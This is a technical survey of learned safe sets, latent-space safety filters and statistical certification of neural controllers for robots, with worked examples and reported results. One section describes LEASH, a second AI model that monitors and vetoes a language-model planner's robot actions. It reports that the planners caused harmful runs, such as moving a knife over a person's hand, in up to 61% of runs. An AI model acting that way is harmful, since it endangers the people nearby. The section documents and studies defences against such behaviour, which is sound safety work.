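Unlike a drone's altitude limits, some safety limits are hard to write as a formula. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, for example, a camera image clearly shows whether the sweets have spilled, but nobody can write down which movements will make them spill. For such tasks, researchers learn the safe set from recorded runs and their outcomes. The recordings usually include failures, and some methods allow more failures while the controller learns.

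### States on successful runs

The idea comes from a setting without failures. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) considers a machine that repeats one task with the same start and goal each time. As in GoSafeOpt, if a run reaches the goal without breaking a constraint, every state along it is safe. The *sampled safe set* contains every state from the successful runs.

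The controller plans a few steps ahead with a model, carries out the first action and then plans again. The last state of every plan must belong to the sampled safe set. This ensures that the controller always has a plan, because if it finds nothing better, it can follow the old plan to the stored state and then take the action recorded there. On the way, a plan may pass through new states, which join the set if the run succeeds. The controller also adds the recorded cost of finishing the task from the plan's last state to the cost of the plan, so no run has a higher total cost than the one before. In a simulation, a car driving around an obstacle took 39 time steps on its first run and 21, 18, 17 and 16 on the next four.

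This guarantee requires an exact model, no disturbances and one successful run to start from. For a race car, that run could be a very slow lap.

Planning is slow when the safe set is a set of separate points, because each plan has to end exactly on one of them. For linear systems, *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) therefore uses the *convex hull*, which contains every weighted average of the stored states. Suppose a cart's position p and speed v change at each step to p + v and v + u, where u is the action, and the cart must stop at p = 0. In one successful run, the cart was at p = −4 with v = 2, and the controller chose u = −1. In another, it was at p = −2 with v = 0, and the controller chose u = 1. Both actions led to p = −2 with v = 1. No run has visited the midpoint, p = −3 with v = 1, but the average action, u = 0, leads from there to the same state.

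This works because a linear system maps an average of states and actions to the same average of the next states. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) extends the result to systems with bounded disturbances. The set must then contain every state that a disturbance could have produced, including those that no run visited.

The hull can be unsafe if the constraints are not convex. If a car passed an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in another, the midpoint may lie inside the obstacle. Nonlinear motion also causes problems, even without obstacles. Suppose a vehicle moves exactly 1 m per step in any direction. Two stored positions are side by side, 2 m apart, and from each the vehicle moved inward at 60° from straight ahead, ending 0.5 m forward and almost on the centre line between them. Both next positions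 are only about half a metre from the midpoint of the starting positions, so a 1 m step from that midpoint cannot end between them.

*Minimum Time Learning Model Predictive Control* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) requires an extra condition to use the convex hull for nonlinear systems. From every average of stored states, some permitted action must lead to an average of the stored next states. Rosolia and Borrelli acknowledge that this is hard to verify in general, and in practice they check it approximately by sampling.

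### LS3: a safe set learned from images

A convex hull is poorly suited to images, because a 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers and averaging two images of a robot arm does not give an image of the arm halfway between the two positions. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaces the convex hull with a classifier. Its algorithm, Latent Space Safe Sets, starts without a model of the robot and learns everything from images, actions and outcomes.

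First, a neural network called an encoder learns to compress each image into 32 numbers, the *latent state*. A group of other networks learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The safe-set classifier then learns to estimate the probability that a latent state belongs to a successful run. It trains on states from successful runs and from all other runs.

Simply labelling all states from unsuccessful runs as unsafe would create many false-unsafe errors. A robot might move correctly for 40 steps and fail on the last one, although its early states were as safe as those of a successful run. Wilcox and colleagues therefore train the classifier f towards the target

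max(1 if the state was on a successful run and 0 otherwise, γ·f(next state)).

If γ = 0.9 and the next state has a score of 1, a state on an unsuccessful run gets a target of 0.9, and the state before it gets about 0.81. The score spreads backwards because a state is probably safe if one action leads from it to a safe state. Without this rule, LS3 did about as well on the simplest task but learned more slowly or performed much worse on the others.

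The estimated safe set contains all latent states with a score at or above a threshold, usually 0.8. At each time step, the planner works as follows:

1. It samples 1,000 short sequences of actions (2,000 on the real robot) and predicts the outcome of each one 20 times.
2. It heavily penalises a sequence if its last state is not in the safe set with sufficient probability, or if a separate classifier puts the chance of breaking a constraint along the way above 20%.
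3. It draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process, for five rounds in total.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

If no sequence ends in the safe set, the planner multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and starts again. For example, if the best available plan ends in a state with a score of 0.45, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41, and the planner accepts the plan. Lowering the threshold keeps the robot moving, but it enlarges the safe set exactly when the robot has no plan that leads back to familiar states. SafeOpt, by contrast, keeps its threshold fixed and stops expanding its safe set when it cannot certify anything new. LS3's scores also have no proven relation to the chance of a failure, so even a fixed threshold would not guarantee safety.

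Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on three simulated tasks: steering a point around an obstacle, moving a two-joint arm around a forbidden zone, and pushing three blocks across a table without pushing any off it. The recordings for the first two tasks included 50 successful runs and 50 with violations. For the third, there were 500 successful runs and 300 with random movements, violations or both. SACfD, one of the comparison algorithms, first imitates the successful runs and then learns by trial and error, with a penalty for violations. The table gives the share of training runs that succeeded and the share with a violation, averaged over ten repetitions:

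| Task | LS3: success / violation | LS3 without the safe set | SACfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point | 98.8% / 0.5% | 81.8% / 1.9% | 0% / 0.6% |
| Moving an arm | 87.0% / 10.2% | 73.6% / 24.7% | 50.2% / 14.6% |
| Pushing blocks | 64.8% / 10.7% | 36.6% / 12.2% | 42.5% / 3.3% |

Removing the safe set from LS3 while keeping its classifier for constraint violations led to fewer successes and more violations on every task. On the pushing task, however, SACfD had less than a third as many violations as LS3. Wilcox and colleagues explain that an algorithm that seldom completes the task also spends less time near the states where violations happen. That is probably only part of the reason, because SACfD also had fewer violations per successful run, about 0.08 compared with 0.17 for LS3.

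In the pushing task, a planning horizon of three steps worked best. With longer plans, the robot explored too far from the safe set, and with one-step plans it could hardly improve on what it had already learned.

LS3 learned to guide a cable past an obstacle on a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. It soon outperformed the human demonstrations. It also broke fewer constraints than the two comparison algorithms, neither of which learned the task. This test had only three repetitions.

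### How many failures a learner needs

A violation rate of 10.7% means about 27 violations in 250 training runs. A learner can learn from fewer violations if it only has to make one particular controller safe, according to Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*. In their setup, a learned constraint specifies the permitted actions in each state. If it forbids the action chosen by the given controller, called the nominal policy, the system takes the nearest permitted action.

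Suppose a car approaching a wall must now brake at 5 m/s² or harder to avoid a crash, but its nominal policy brakes at 3 m/s². The nearest safe action is 5, which differs from the nominal action by 2. The constraint must permit braking at 5 and forbid every unsafe action at least as close to 3, which means braking at anything from 1 up to but not including 5. These unsafe actions form the *critical set*. Coasting and accelerating are also unsafe, but wrongly permitting them does no harm, because the car would still brake at 5, which is closer to 3.

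Massiani and colleagues prove that a constraint produces the best safe version of the nominal policy if and only if it permits that version's actions and excludes the critical set in every state from which failure is still avoidable. The constraint can therefore contain false-safe errors, unlike the inner approximations that most other methods aim for. The learner also needs no special exploration strategy, because if it follows the nominal policy within the current constraint, it keeps trying actions from the critical set until it learns to exclude them.

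Each such action puts the system on a path to failure, so this learner has to fail sometimes. The researchers tested it on a toy model of a hovering vehicle with one state variable and one action, using a GP to learn the constraint. Over 20 runs of at most ten steps, the learner collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in run 15. The final constraint left out 43% of the viable set, which is the set of state-action pairs after which failure can still be avoided. Yet the policy was safe in nearly every state where failure was avoidable. Its actions differed from the best safe ones by 2% of the action range on average and by 10% at most.

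When the nominal policy chose actions at random, every unsafe action mattered, so the learner had to explore the whole boundary. After 197 samples, its constraint missed only 9% of the viable set.

The four failures amount to one in every five runs, on a system far simpler than a robot with a camera. The result also depends on the nominal policy staying the same. If the car's policy changes from gentle braking to accelerating, the critical set changes too, and a false-safe error that used to be harmless can cause a crash. A controller that keeps learning would therefore have to keep checking its constraint, and might fail again.

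### Safety filters for camera images

LS3 labels a state safe if it resembles states on successful runs of one task. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, instead learn what a failure looks like and calculate which states inevitably lead to it. The resulting filter can protect any controller, including a human operator, and works like this:

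1. A *world model*, a neural network that encodes images and predicts how actions change them, learns from recorded runs.
2. A classifier learns from labelled images to give a negative value to latent states that show a failure.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm approximates the reachability value function, using the classifier's output as the margin and the world model's predictions as the motion. It also learns a backup policy.
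4. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the value there is at or below a small threshold, the backup policy takes over.

The robot doesn't have to fail again while it learns the value function, because the algorithm uses only recorded data and predictions. In one simulated run, an arm knocked over two blocks while reaching for a third. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

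Nakamura and colleagues measured the filter's errors on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a computer can calculate the true safe set. They trained the world model on 2,000 runs with random steering. Using only images and the car's heading, the filter wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe. The same learning algorithm with full knowledge of the state and dynamics wrongly labelled 1.1% safe and 0.8% unsafe. They also tested the backup policies from 250 starting states in which a perfect controller would have avoided the obstacle. The image-based policy avoided it in 240 and the policy with full knowledge in 246. A correct "safe" label means only that some controller can prevent the failure, so the learned backup policy may still fail.

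In the block-lifting task, the unfiltered controller knocked over a block in 18 of 50 runs and lifted the target block safely in the other 32. With the filter, it knocked over a block in 10 runs and succeeded in 40. A filter that instead learned the risk of failure prevented nearly as many of these failures only with a strict threshold. The controller then knocked over a block in 11 runs but left the task unfinished in 35.

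For the bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs with a real robot arm: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which the arm lifted the bag without spilling and 150 in which it spilled. They labelled the failures by hand. They tested the filter on a controller that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was secretly sealed. Without the filter, this controller often spilled about 85% of the contents. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, and all but one of the remaining spills lost less than 5% of the contents. The filter did not hinder a good controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

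Spilling sweets does little harm, so researchers could record 150 failures. For failures that would injure someone or destroy the robot, engineers would need a simulator or a harmless substitute.

### Images unlike the training data

Gaps in the training data can make a latent filter too cautious or not cautious enough. In one test, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on data from a car that never turned right. The filter wrongly labelled states unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. The researchers also report that the filter for the real robot arm still worked with bags of other colours and changed backgrounds.

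Leaving a failure out of the training data is more dangerous than leaving out an action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car with two forbidden areas, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe position. A value function trained on such predictions labels the approach to the area safe. Checking whether the predicted image looks familiar doesn't help, because the false prediction looks normal.

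The UNISafe method checks whether the step from one state to the next is familiar. Several networks, trained separately on the same data, each predict the next latent state as a normal distribution. To separate a lack of knowledge from ordinary noise, the method measures the networks' disagreement, which is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If two networks predict the same position with the same standard deviation of 0.1 m, the disagreement is 0, even though both are uncertain. With the same standard deviations and means 0.2 m apart, it is 0.38, and it approaches 0.69 as the means move further apart.

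UNISafe treats a disagreement above a threshold as a failure, like a spill or a collision. The reachability calculation then finds the states from which the robot can avoid both known failures and unfamiliar steps, and the backup policy steers it back towards familiar states. Seo and colleagues tested this on three tasks with camera images, including one in which a human operator used a real robot arm to play the block-stacking game Jenga. They report that UNISafe prevented failures even when the training data covered only part of what could go wrong.

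Conformal prediction sets the threshold, using recorded runs held back from training, so that the method classifies a chosen share of familiar steps as familiar. This limits unnecessary interventions but does not guarantee that the networks will disagree about an unfamiliar step. If they all make the same mistake, the filter can still label a dangerous state safe.

The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures prediction errors while the robot is running by comparing the latent state that the world model predicted with the one inferred from the current image. It uses recent errors to build a set of plausible latent states, then takes the lowest safety value in that set. The filter becomes more cautious when the predictions get worse, as the quadrotor's filter did when its measurements did not match the GP's predictions. This filter can react to an error only after it appears in the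 images, whereas UNISafe can reject an unfamiliar step before the robot takes it.

### Judging a robot's actions without a safe set

All these methods need examples of the failures they are meant to prevent, or at least of normal behaviour. A household robot faces hazards that nobody has recorded, such as carrying a drink over a laptop. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) addresses these hazards by having one AI model check the actions proposed by another, rather than by estimating a safe set.

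A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plans the robot's movements. A second model, Jev, takes the camera images, the user's request, the proposed action and a written safety policy as input, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The system rejects the action if the score is at or below a threshold. It checks the whole task before the robot starts, each action before the robot carries it out, and any pouring or gripper opening immediately before it happens.

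Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 92 simulated tasks with three runs each. They counted a run as harmful if it caused harm or created a serious risk of it, for example by moving a knife over someone's hand. The planner in both columns is the same:

| Planner | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% |
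| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% |

The share of runs that completed the task safely rose for all four planners, and the checks added less than 2% to the average running time of the two best-protected ones. On a real arm with LEASH, four of five planners caused no harm in 13 tasks, and the fifth, Grok 4.7, caused harm in 5, down from 10. Each task was run only once per planner, so a true harm rate as high as 20% is compatible with the result of no harm in 13 tasks at 95% confidence.

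Both LEASH and LS3 compare a learned score with a threshold, but a high score in LEASH doesn't indicate whether the robot will still be able to avoid failure a few seconds later. LEASH also has no backup policy, so after a rejection the arm waits while the planner proposes something else. Waiting is usually safe for a robot arm on a table, but not for a falling drone.

LEASH detects hazards that depend on what objects are for, while a safety filter deals with hazards from motion. A filter that only prevents collisions would let an arm lower a phone smoothly into a bowl of water. Conversely, some of the harm that remained with GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unstable movements. In physical tests, the robot struck the table under each model's control, and under Grok 4.7 it also hit its own wrist camera.

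The real robot also made the equivalent of false-unsafe errors when people were nearby. When the task was to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife, the four planners that had caused no harm all failed to complete it safely, with or without LEASH. Many of these runs ended before the robot began the movement.

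## Measuring the error of a safe set computed by a neural network

Nakamura and colleagues could count their image-based filter's wrong labels because their simulated car had only three state variables, so a computer could calculate the true safe set on a grid. With nine variables and 101 values for each, the grid would have about 10¹⁸ points, too many to compute. A neural network can still approximate the reachability value function for such a system, and random testing can bound the network's error without the true safe set.

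### Why a trained network has no error bound

DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states and times. The memory it needs depends on how complicated the value function is, not on the size of a grid. A low training error shows that the equation nearly holds at the sampled states, but does not limit the error elsewhere. Small errors can also build up, because the values at one time determine those at earlier times. Unlike a GP, the network gives no standard deviation with its predictions.

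*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) compares the network with the backup policy it defines, which always takes the action that raises the learned value fastest. Lin and Bansal simulate this policy from a state and record the smallest margin along the way. The run fails if the margin reaches zero, whatever value the network gave the state. If the run succeeds, the state is safe for the time simulated, because at least one controller avoids failure from there.

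Their correction raises the threshold for calling a state safe to the highest learned value of any failing state. Suppose that five simulations give these results:

| State | Learned value | Smallest margin in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 m | 0.7 m |
| B | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |
| C | 0.3 m | −0.1 m |
| D | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| E | −0.2 m | −0.3 m |

The original threshold of zero accepts A, B, C and D, although the run from C failed. Raising the threshold to 0.3 m leaves only A and B. Excluding D is a false-unsafe error, because D is safe. If an engineer could simulate every state, the corrected set would contain no false-safe errors.

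### How many simulations are enough

A finite sample may miss some failing states with even higher learned values. Suppose the engineer draws N states independently from a fixed distribution over the whole state space and sets the threshold as above. For any threshold t, let p(t) be the probability that a random state has a learned value above t and fails in simulation. This probability falls as t rises. Let t* be the threshold at which it equals ε.

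If the sample contains a failing state with a value above t*, the new threshold will also be above t*, and p will be at most ε. So p can exceed ε only if all N draws miss these states. Each draw misses them with probability 1 − ε, so all N do with probability (1 − ε)^N. (If p is below ε at every threshold, the bound already holds.) With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the probability that a new random state is both accepted and unsafe is therefore at most ε.

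For ε = 0.001 and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, N must be at least ln(10⁻⁶)/ln(0.999), or 13,809. Halving ε roughly doubles this minimum, while raising the confidence to 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ with ε still at 0.001 increases it only to 36,823. The minimum does not depend on the number of state variables.

The bound is a fraction of all random states, including those the network rejects. If the corrected set contains 20% of states, up to 0.5% (0.001/0.2) of the accepted states may be unsafe. Reducing that limit to 0.1% would take about 69,000 simulations.

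Lin and Bansal avoid the division by sampling only from the accepted set. After each round, they raise the threshold and draw N new states from the smaller set, until a round produces no failures. Their formula for N is (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), where β is the tolerated probability that the sample is misleading. With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683, about twice as many states as necessary. Each extra round adds a chance of drawing a misleading sample, but the surplus states make that risk negligible. The algorithm usually stopped after three or four rounds.

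### What the correction removed

Lin and Bansal first tested a car with three state variables that had to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. They stopped the training after 8,000 passes instead of the usual 100,000. The resulting network labelled some unsafe states safe, and the algorithm raised its threshold to 0.37 m, more than the obstacle's radius. The car then hit the obstacle when starting from three of a million new states in the corrected set.

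Most of the errors occurred at headings near 180°, but the higher threshold also removed safe states at headings where the network was accurate. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict where the failures would be worst, divided the states into ten groups by its predictions and gave each group its own threshold, which enlarged the safe set by 35%. The fully trained network didn't need this correction. It had classified some safe states as unsafe, so the algorithm lowered the threshold slightly below zero.

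For three cars avoiding one another, a system with nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. After the correction, five of a million new states led to a collision. The failure rate was also five in a million for a simulated rocket with six state variables that had to reach a landing zone. Both rates are far below the guaranteed limit of one in a thousand, as expected after tens of thousands of runs without a failure.

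### Tolerating some failures

A single bad state with a high learned value can force the threshold up and discard a large region that is almost entirely safe. In 2023, Lin and Bansal therefore allowed the accepted set to contain some failing samples. If k of N runs fail, the unsafe fraction of the set is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

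where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The sum is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true unsafe fraction is ε. With k = 0, it is the earlier expression, (1 − ε)^N.

This result comes from *scenario optimization*, a method for choosing a design from random samples of its constraints. *Conformal prediction* gives the same inequality by ranking the samples. Suppose the engineer sorts N simulated states by their smallest margin and draws one more state in the same way. The new state is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. If k of the N runs failed, the new state is therefore safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1).

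This probability averages over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. For one particular sample, Lin and Bansal describe the safe fraction by a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1, and its lower tail equals the sum above. In one test with the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of the set was safe. Lin and Bansal also prove that, in general, the most common form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimization.

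Tolerating failures let Lin and Bansal certify a much larger safe set for the three cars. Lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, presumably measured as a share of the state space they considered, but it also made the permitted unsafe fraction 26 times as large.

A better network can enlarge the set without this sacrifice. Lin and Bansal retrained theirs on simulated outcomes, giving errors that overstated safety a thousand times as much weight as errors that understated it. They then tested the new set with the same backup policy. At a safety level of 99.99% and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, the certified volumes were:

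| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding collisions | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last case, the original network's values were so unreliable that no threshold gave a usable set. The backup policy was evidently better than the values indicated, since the retraining did not change it.

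The inequality applies to a set chosen before the test. An engineer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one has to add up the chances of error for all of them. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, the chances for a million thresholds add up to only 10⁻¹⁰.

### Failures at the edge of the set

The bound is an average over the distribution of test states, but a safety filter uses its backup policy only at the edge of the accepted set. Suppose 0.1% of the accepted states are unsafe, and these unsafe states all lie in a strip along the edge that makes up 2% of the set. Then 5% of the strip is unsafe. If a learner reaches a random point in the strip in every run, each run has a 5% chance of failure, and at least one failure in 100 runs is almost certain.

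A learner can reach such states more often than random sampling would. If late braking saves time, for example, training steers the learner towards states where the network wrongly permits it. The learner could then fail in every run even though the average error over random states stayed at 0.1%. The GP bounds for SafeOpt cover all points at once, so they avoid this weakness if their assumptions hold.

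If the learner is at most c times as likely as a test state to be in any given region, a test bound of ε limits the learner's probability of being in an accepted but unsafe state to at most cε. With c = 50, a bound of 0.1% becomes 5%. Without a limit on c, the test gives no useful bound for the learner. Engineers can reduce the problem by testing a thin layer along the edge of the set separately, by certifying several regions one by one, as Lin and Bansal did with their ten groups, or by drawing the test states from runs of the controller.

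### Calibrating the switch to the backup policy

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) drew one test state from each of 10,000 runs in which an ordinary controller operated the system and a learned backup policy took over when the learned value fell to zero. From each state, they simulated the backup policy and measured how much the network had overestimated the result. They used the 94th percentile of these overestimates as a safety margin. If the margin is 1.0, the filter switches to the backup as soon as the predicted value of the next state drops to 1.0.

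The new margin changes when the filter switches, and therefore which states the backup policy encounters. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this can violate the assumption behind the calibration. They tested the filter on a car with a ten-variable model that had to overtake one vehicle and avoid another coming towards it. They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights:

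| Controller | Safety margin | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | 46% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five networks | one for each | 4% |

The network with the largest margin had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that its filter switched so early that the backup policy started from states unlike those in its training. This is plausible, but a large margin also indicates a poor network, so comparing networks cannot separate the two causes. They also increased the margin for the same network and found that violations did not steadily decrease, which is more direct evidence for their explanation.

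The combined filter lets the ordinary controller continue if at least one of the five networks' ratings for the next state, minus that network's margin, indicates that the state is safe. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy of the network with the highest rating. Each rating may be too high in 6% of cases, so the highest of the five may be too high in up to 30%. In the test, the combination still did almost as well as the best single network, but each controller had only 50 runs, so the difference between 2% and 4% is a single run.

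Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage that does not depend on the first calibration. They fix the complete controller, including the filter, run it from new starting states and count the failures. Lin and Bansal's formula then applies to whole runs of the controller that will be used. With two failures in 50 runs, for example, the failure rate would be at most about 12%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for starting states from the same distribution, but it accounts for all the states that the controller reaches from them.

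### A thousand runs without a failure

Engineers can test a neural controller in this way even if it has no value function. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to keep a car with three state variables close to a planned path around obstacles. For each of three paths, they simulated 1,000 runs with random starting states and disturbances. The car avoided the obstacles and reached its target in every run, so they certified the next run as safe with 99.9% confidence.

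This figure is the average from the ranking argument, 1,000/1,001. At 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Each simulation took about 0.025 seconds, so 300,000 runs would have taken a little over two hours and, if none had failed, would have lowered the limit to 0.001%.

Xu and colleagues assume that starting states and disturbances are independent and come from the same distribution in testing and in use. In their test, they drew a new disturbance from a uniform distribution at every step. A real crosswind can push a car in the same direction for several seconds, which is very unlikely in such a test.

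### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

An average guarantee is less useful for a control barrier function, because the system can leave the safe set through a single bad state on the boundary. MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025), in *CPED-NCBFs*, train a neural barrier function on demonstrations by an expert controller. The function should be positive near the demonstrated states, be negative in a layer around them, and not fall too quickly under the expert's actions. They treat the layer as unsafe because the expert did not go there, which keeps the learned set close to the demonstrations.

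After a first round of training, they measure on separate data how badly the network violates each of these conditions. A high percentile of the violations becomes a margin that the network has to meet in a second round. For a simulated vehicle that could steer and change speed, they compared this method with a fixed margin:

| Training samples | Unsafe runs with fixed margin | Unsafe runs with measured margin |
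|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The measured margin helped most when there was little data. With 10,000 samples, the difference was too small to matter.

With high confidence, the theorem limits violations larger than the measured amount to at most a chosen fraction of each region. It does not guarantee that the conditions hold everywhere, so it doesn't prove that the set is forward invariant. The measurement also applies only to the network before retraining. MS and colleagues propose repeating the process until no violations remain at the chosen percentile, but the final network then needs a test on data not used to decide when to stop.

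### Conformal reachability during training

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use conformal prediction while the policy is still learning. Their algorithm, ReCORS, does not know the equations of motion. It works as follows:

1. It collects new runs with the current policy and updates a neural network that predicts the next state.
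2. A second network learns how wide an interval around each prediction must be to contain most of the true next states.
3. The algorithm updates the policy to earn more reward and to keep the predicted states, including their intervals, away from unsafe states.
4. When it succeeds for a given number of steps, or after a set number of rounds, it extends the number of steps by one.

The learned intervals only guide the training. For the final guarantee, Ma and colleagues calibrate new ones on 1,000 runs, so that all the true states of a run lie inside its intervals with a probability of at least 1 − α. They then check N = 2,000 further starting states. If a share s of them has no interval that touches an unsafe state, their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

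(s − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

They set α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the bound is only 83%.

The theorem assumes that the intervals are reliable for every fixed starting state. Standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, and Barber and colleagues showed that the stronger property cannot be achieved without further assumptions. Subtracting α from the first factor instead of multiplying by 1 − α easily corrects the theorem, and lowers the highest possible bound slightly, to 82.6%.

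Counting failures would give a better bound on the probability of a safe run. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs had failed, an engineer could be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of runs would be safe. But the learner can use the intervals to work out how to change its policy, which it cannot do with a count of zero failures.

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other learning algorithms in seven simulated environments, one with 72 state variables. For a cart balancing a pole, ReCORS had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the others had one beyond 20. In the drone tasks, two of the other algorithms also had good guarantees over long periods, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still. In other tasks, some algorithms earned more reward than ReCORS but were much less safe. All the guarantees cover a fixed number of steps, so they do not describe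 a set in which the system can stay forever.

### Certifying again after every update

A certificate applies to one controller, and each training update produces a new one, so the simplest remedy is to repeat the test after every update. With 13,809 simulations per test, 1,000 updates need about 14 million simulations. At 0.025 seconds each, the time Xu and colleagues needed for their car, this takes four days on one computer. The chance of a misleading sample in any of the 1,000 tests is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.1%. On a real drone, a single test with ten-second flights would take 38 hours in the air, and the new policy would have to fly before anyone knew whether it was safe.

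In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) certify the next policy before using it. They consider a car driving near a pedestrian who may react to how it drives. The car needs a safety distance based on the pedestrian's behaviour, but a plan with a new distance may change that behaviour, in which case data collected under the old plan no longer represents how the pedestrian behaves under the new one.

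Their solution is to limit how much the car's behaviour can change from one plan to the next. Suppose that under the current plan, 95% of pedestrians stay within 1.2 m of their predicted path. If the next plan changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.1 m/s² at any step, and this can move a pedestrian by at most 0.3 m, then at least 95% will stay within 1.5 m. After driving with the new plan, the car has new data and can repeat the calculation.

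This requires assuming Lipschitz constants for the motion of both the car and the pedestrian, which random testing did not. The limit also grows with the length of the plan. If every step can enlarge a difference by 5%, 100 steps can enlarge it by a factor of about 130. The engineer must already know a safe distance for the first plan, much as SafeOpt needs an initial safe set.

The method also needs many runs. To allow for an unrepresentative sample, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues subtract √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the permitted failure rate α, where n is the number of runs and δ is the accepted chance of such a sample. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the reduced rate is above zero only with more than 920 runs. Over 100 updates, the chances of an unrepresentative sample could add up to 100%. Lowering δ to 0.0001 keeps the total at 1% but doubles the number of runs needed per update.

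They argue that other extensions of conformal prediction are less suitable here. Weighting old data to resemble new data requires an estimate of how the two distributions differ. Adaptive methods keep adjusting the margin after each error, but they guarantee only an average error rate over time, which a car could meet even if its errors were concentrated at one dangerous crossing.

### When the simulator is wrong

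Certificates from simulated runs also depend on the simulator. Sahin and colleagues' simulated car always stayed in its lane when the assumed friction was right, but often left it when the assumption was wrong. A certificate computed only from runs with the right friction would not have reflected these failures. An engineer can draw the friction at random in each simulation, so that the bound covers a range of roads. But the bound is then an average over roads as well as states, and it still omits any effect the simulator does not model.

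*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) corrects a quadrotor's simple model with measurements taken during flight. A neural network learns the difference between the model and the quadrotor's actual motion, for example the effect of wind. Conformal prediction turns the network's recent errors into a margin for a safety filter, giving newer errors more weight. After each network update, the method discards the old errors because they describe a network that is no longer in use.

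In the physical test, a 38-gram drone flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. The filter chose actions 100 times a second, and the method recalculated the margin ten times a second. The target was for the intervals to contain the true disturbance 90% of the time, and the drone kept a safe distance from both obstacles. In simulations with other disturbances, Pan and colleagues lowered the target to 60% because wider intervals made the controller too cautious at the start. The intervals contained the true disturbance 57% to 67% of the time, and the simulated robot never hit an obstacle.

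The interval is meant to contain the true disturbance 90% of the time, so with 100 decisions a second it would miss about ten times a second. A miss rarely causes a collision by itself, since the disturbance may push the drone away from the obstacle or the drone may be far from it. The safe flights support the method, but the 90% target is not the probability that a flight is safe.

The intervals in these tests also use an approximate measurement of the disturbance. Pan and colleagues derive a rigorous version, which needs Lipschitz constants for the disturbance, the network and the path. In one simulation, it kept the robot an average of 1.09 m from the obstacle after the first 20 seconds, compared with 0.05 m for the approximate version.

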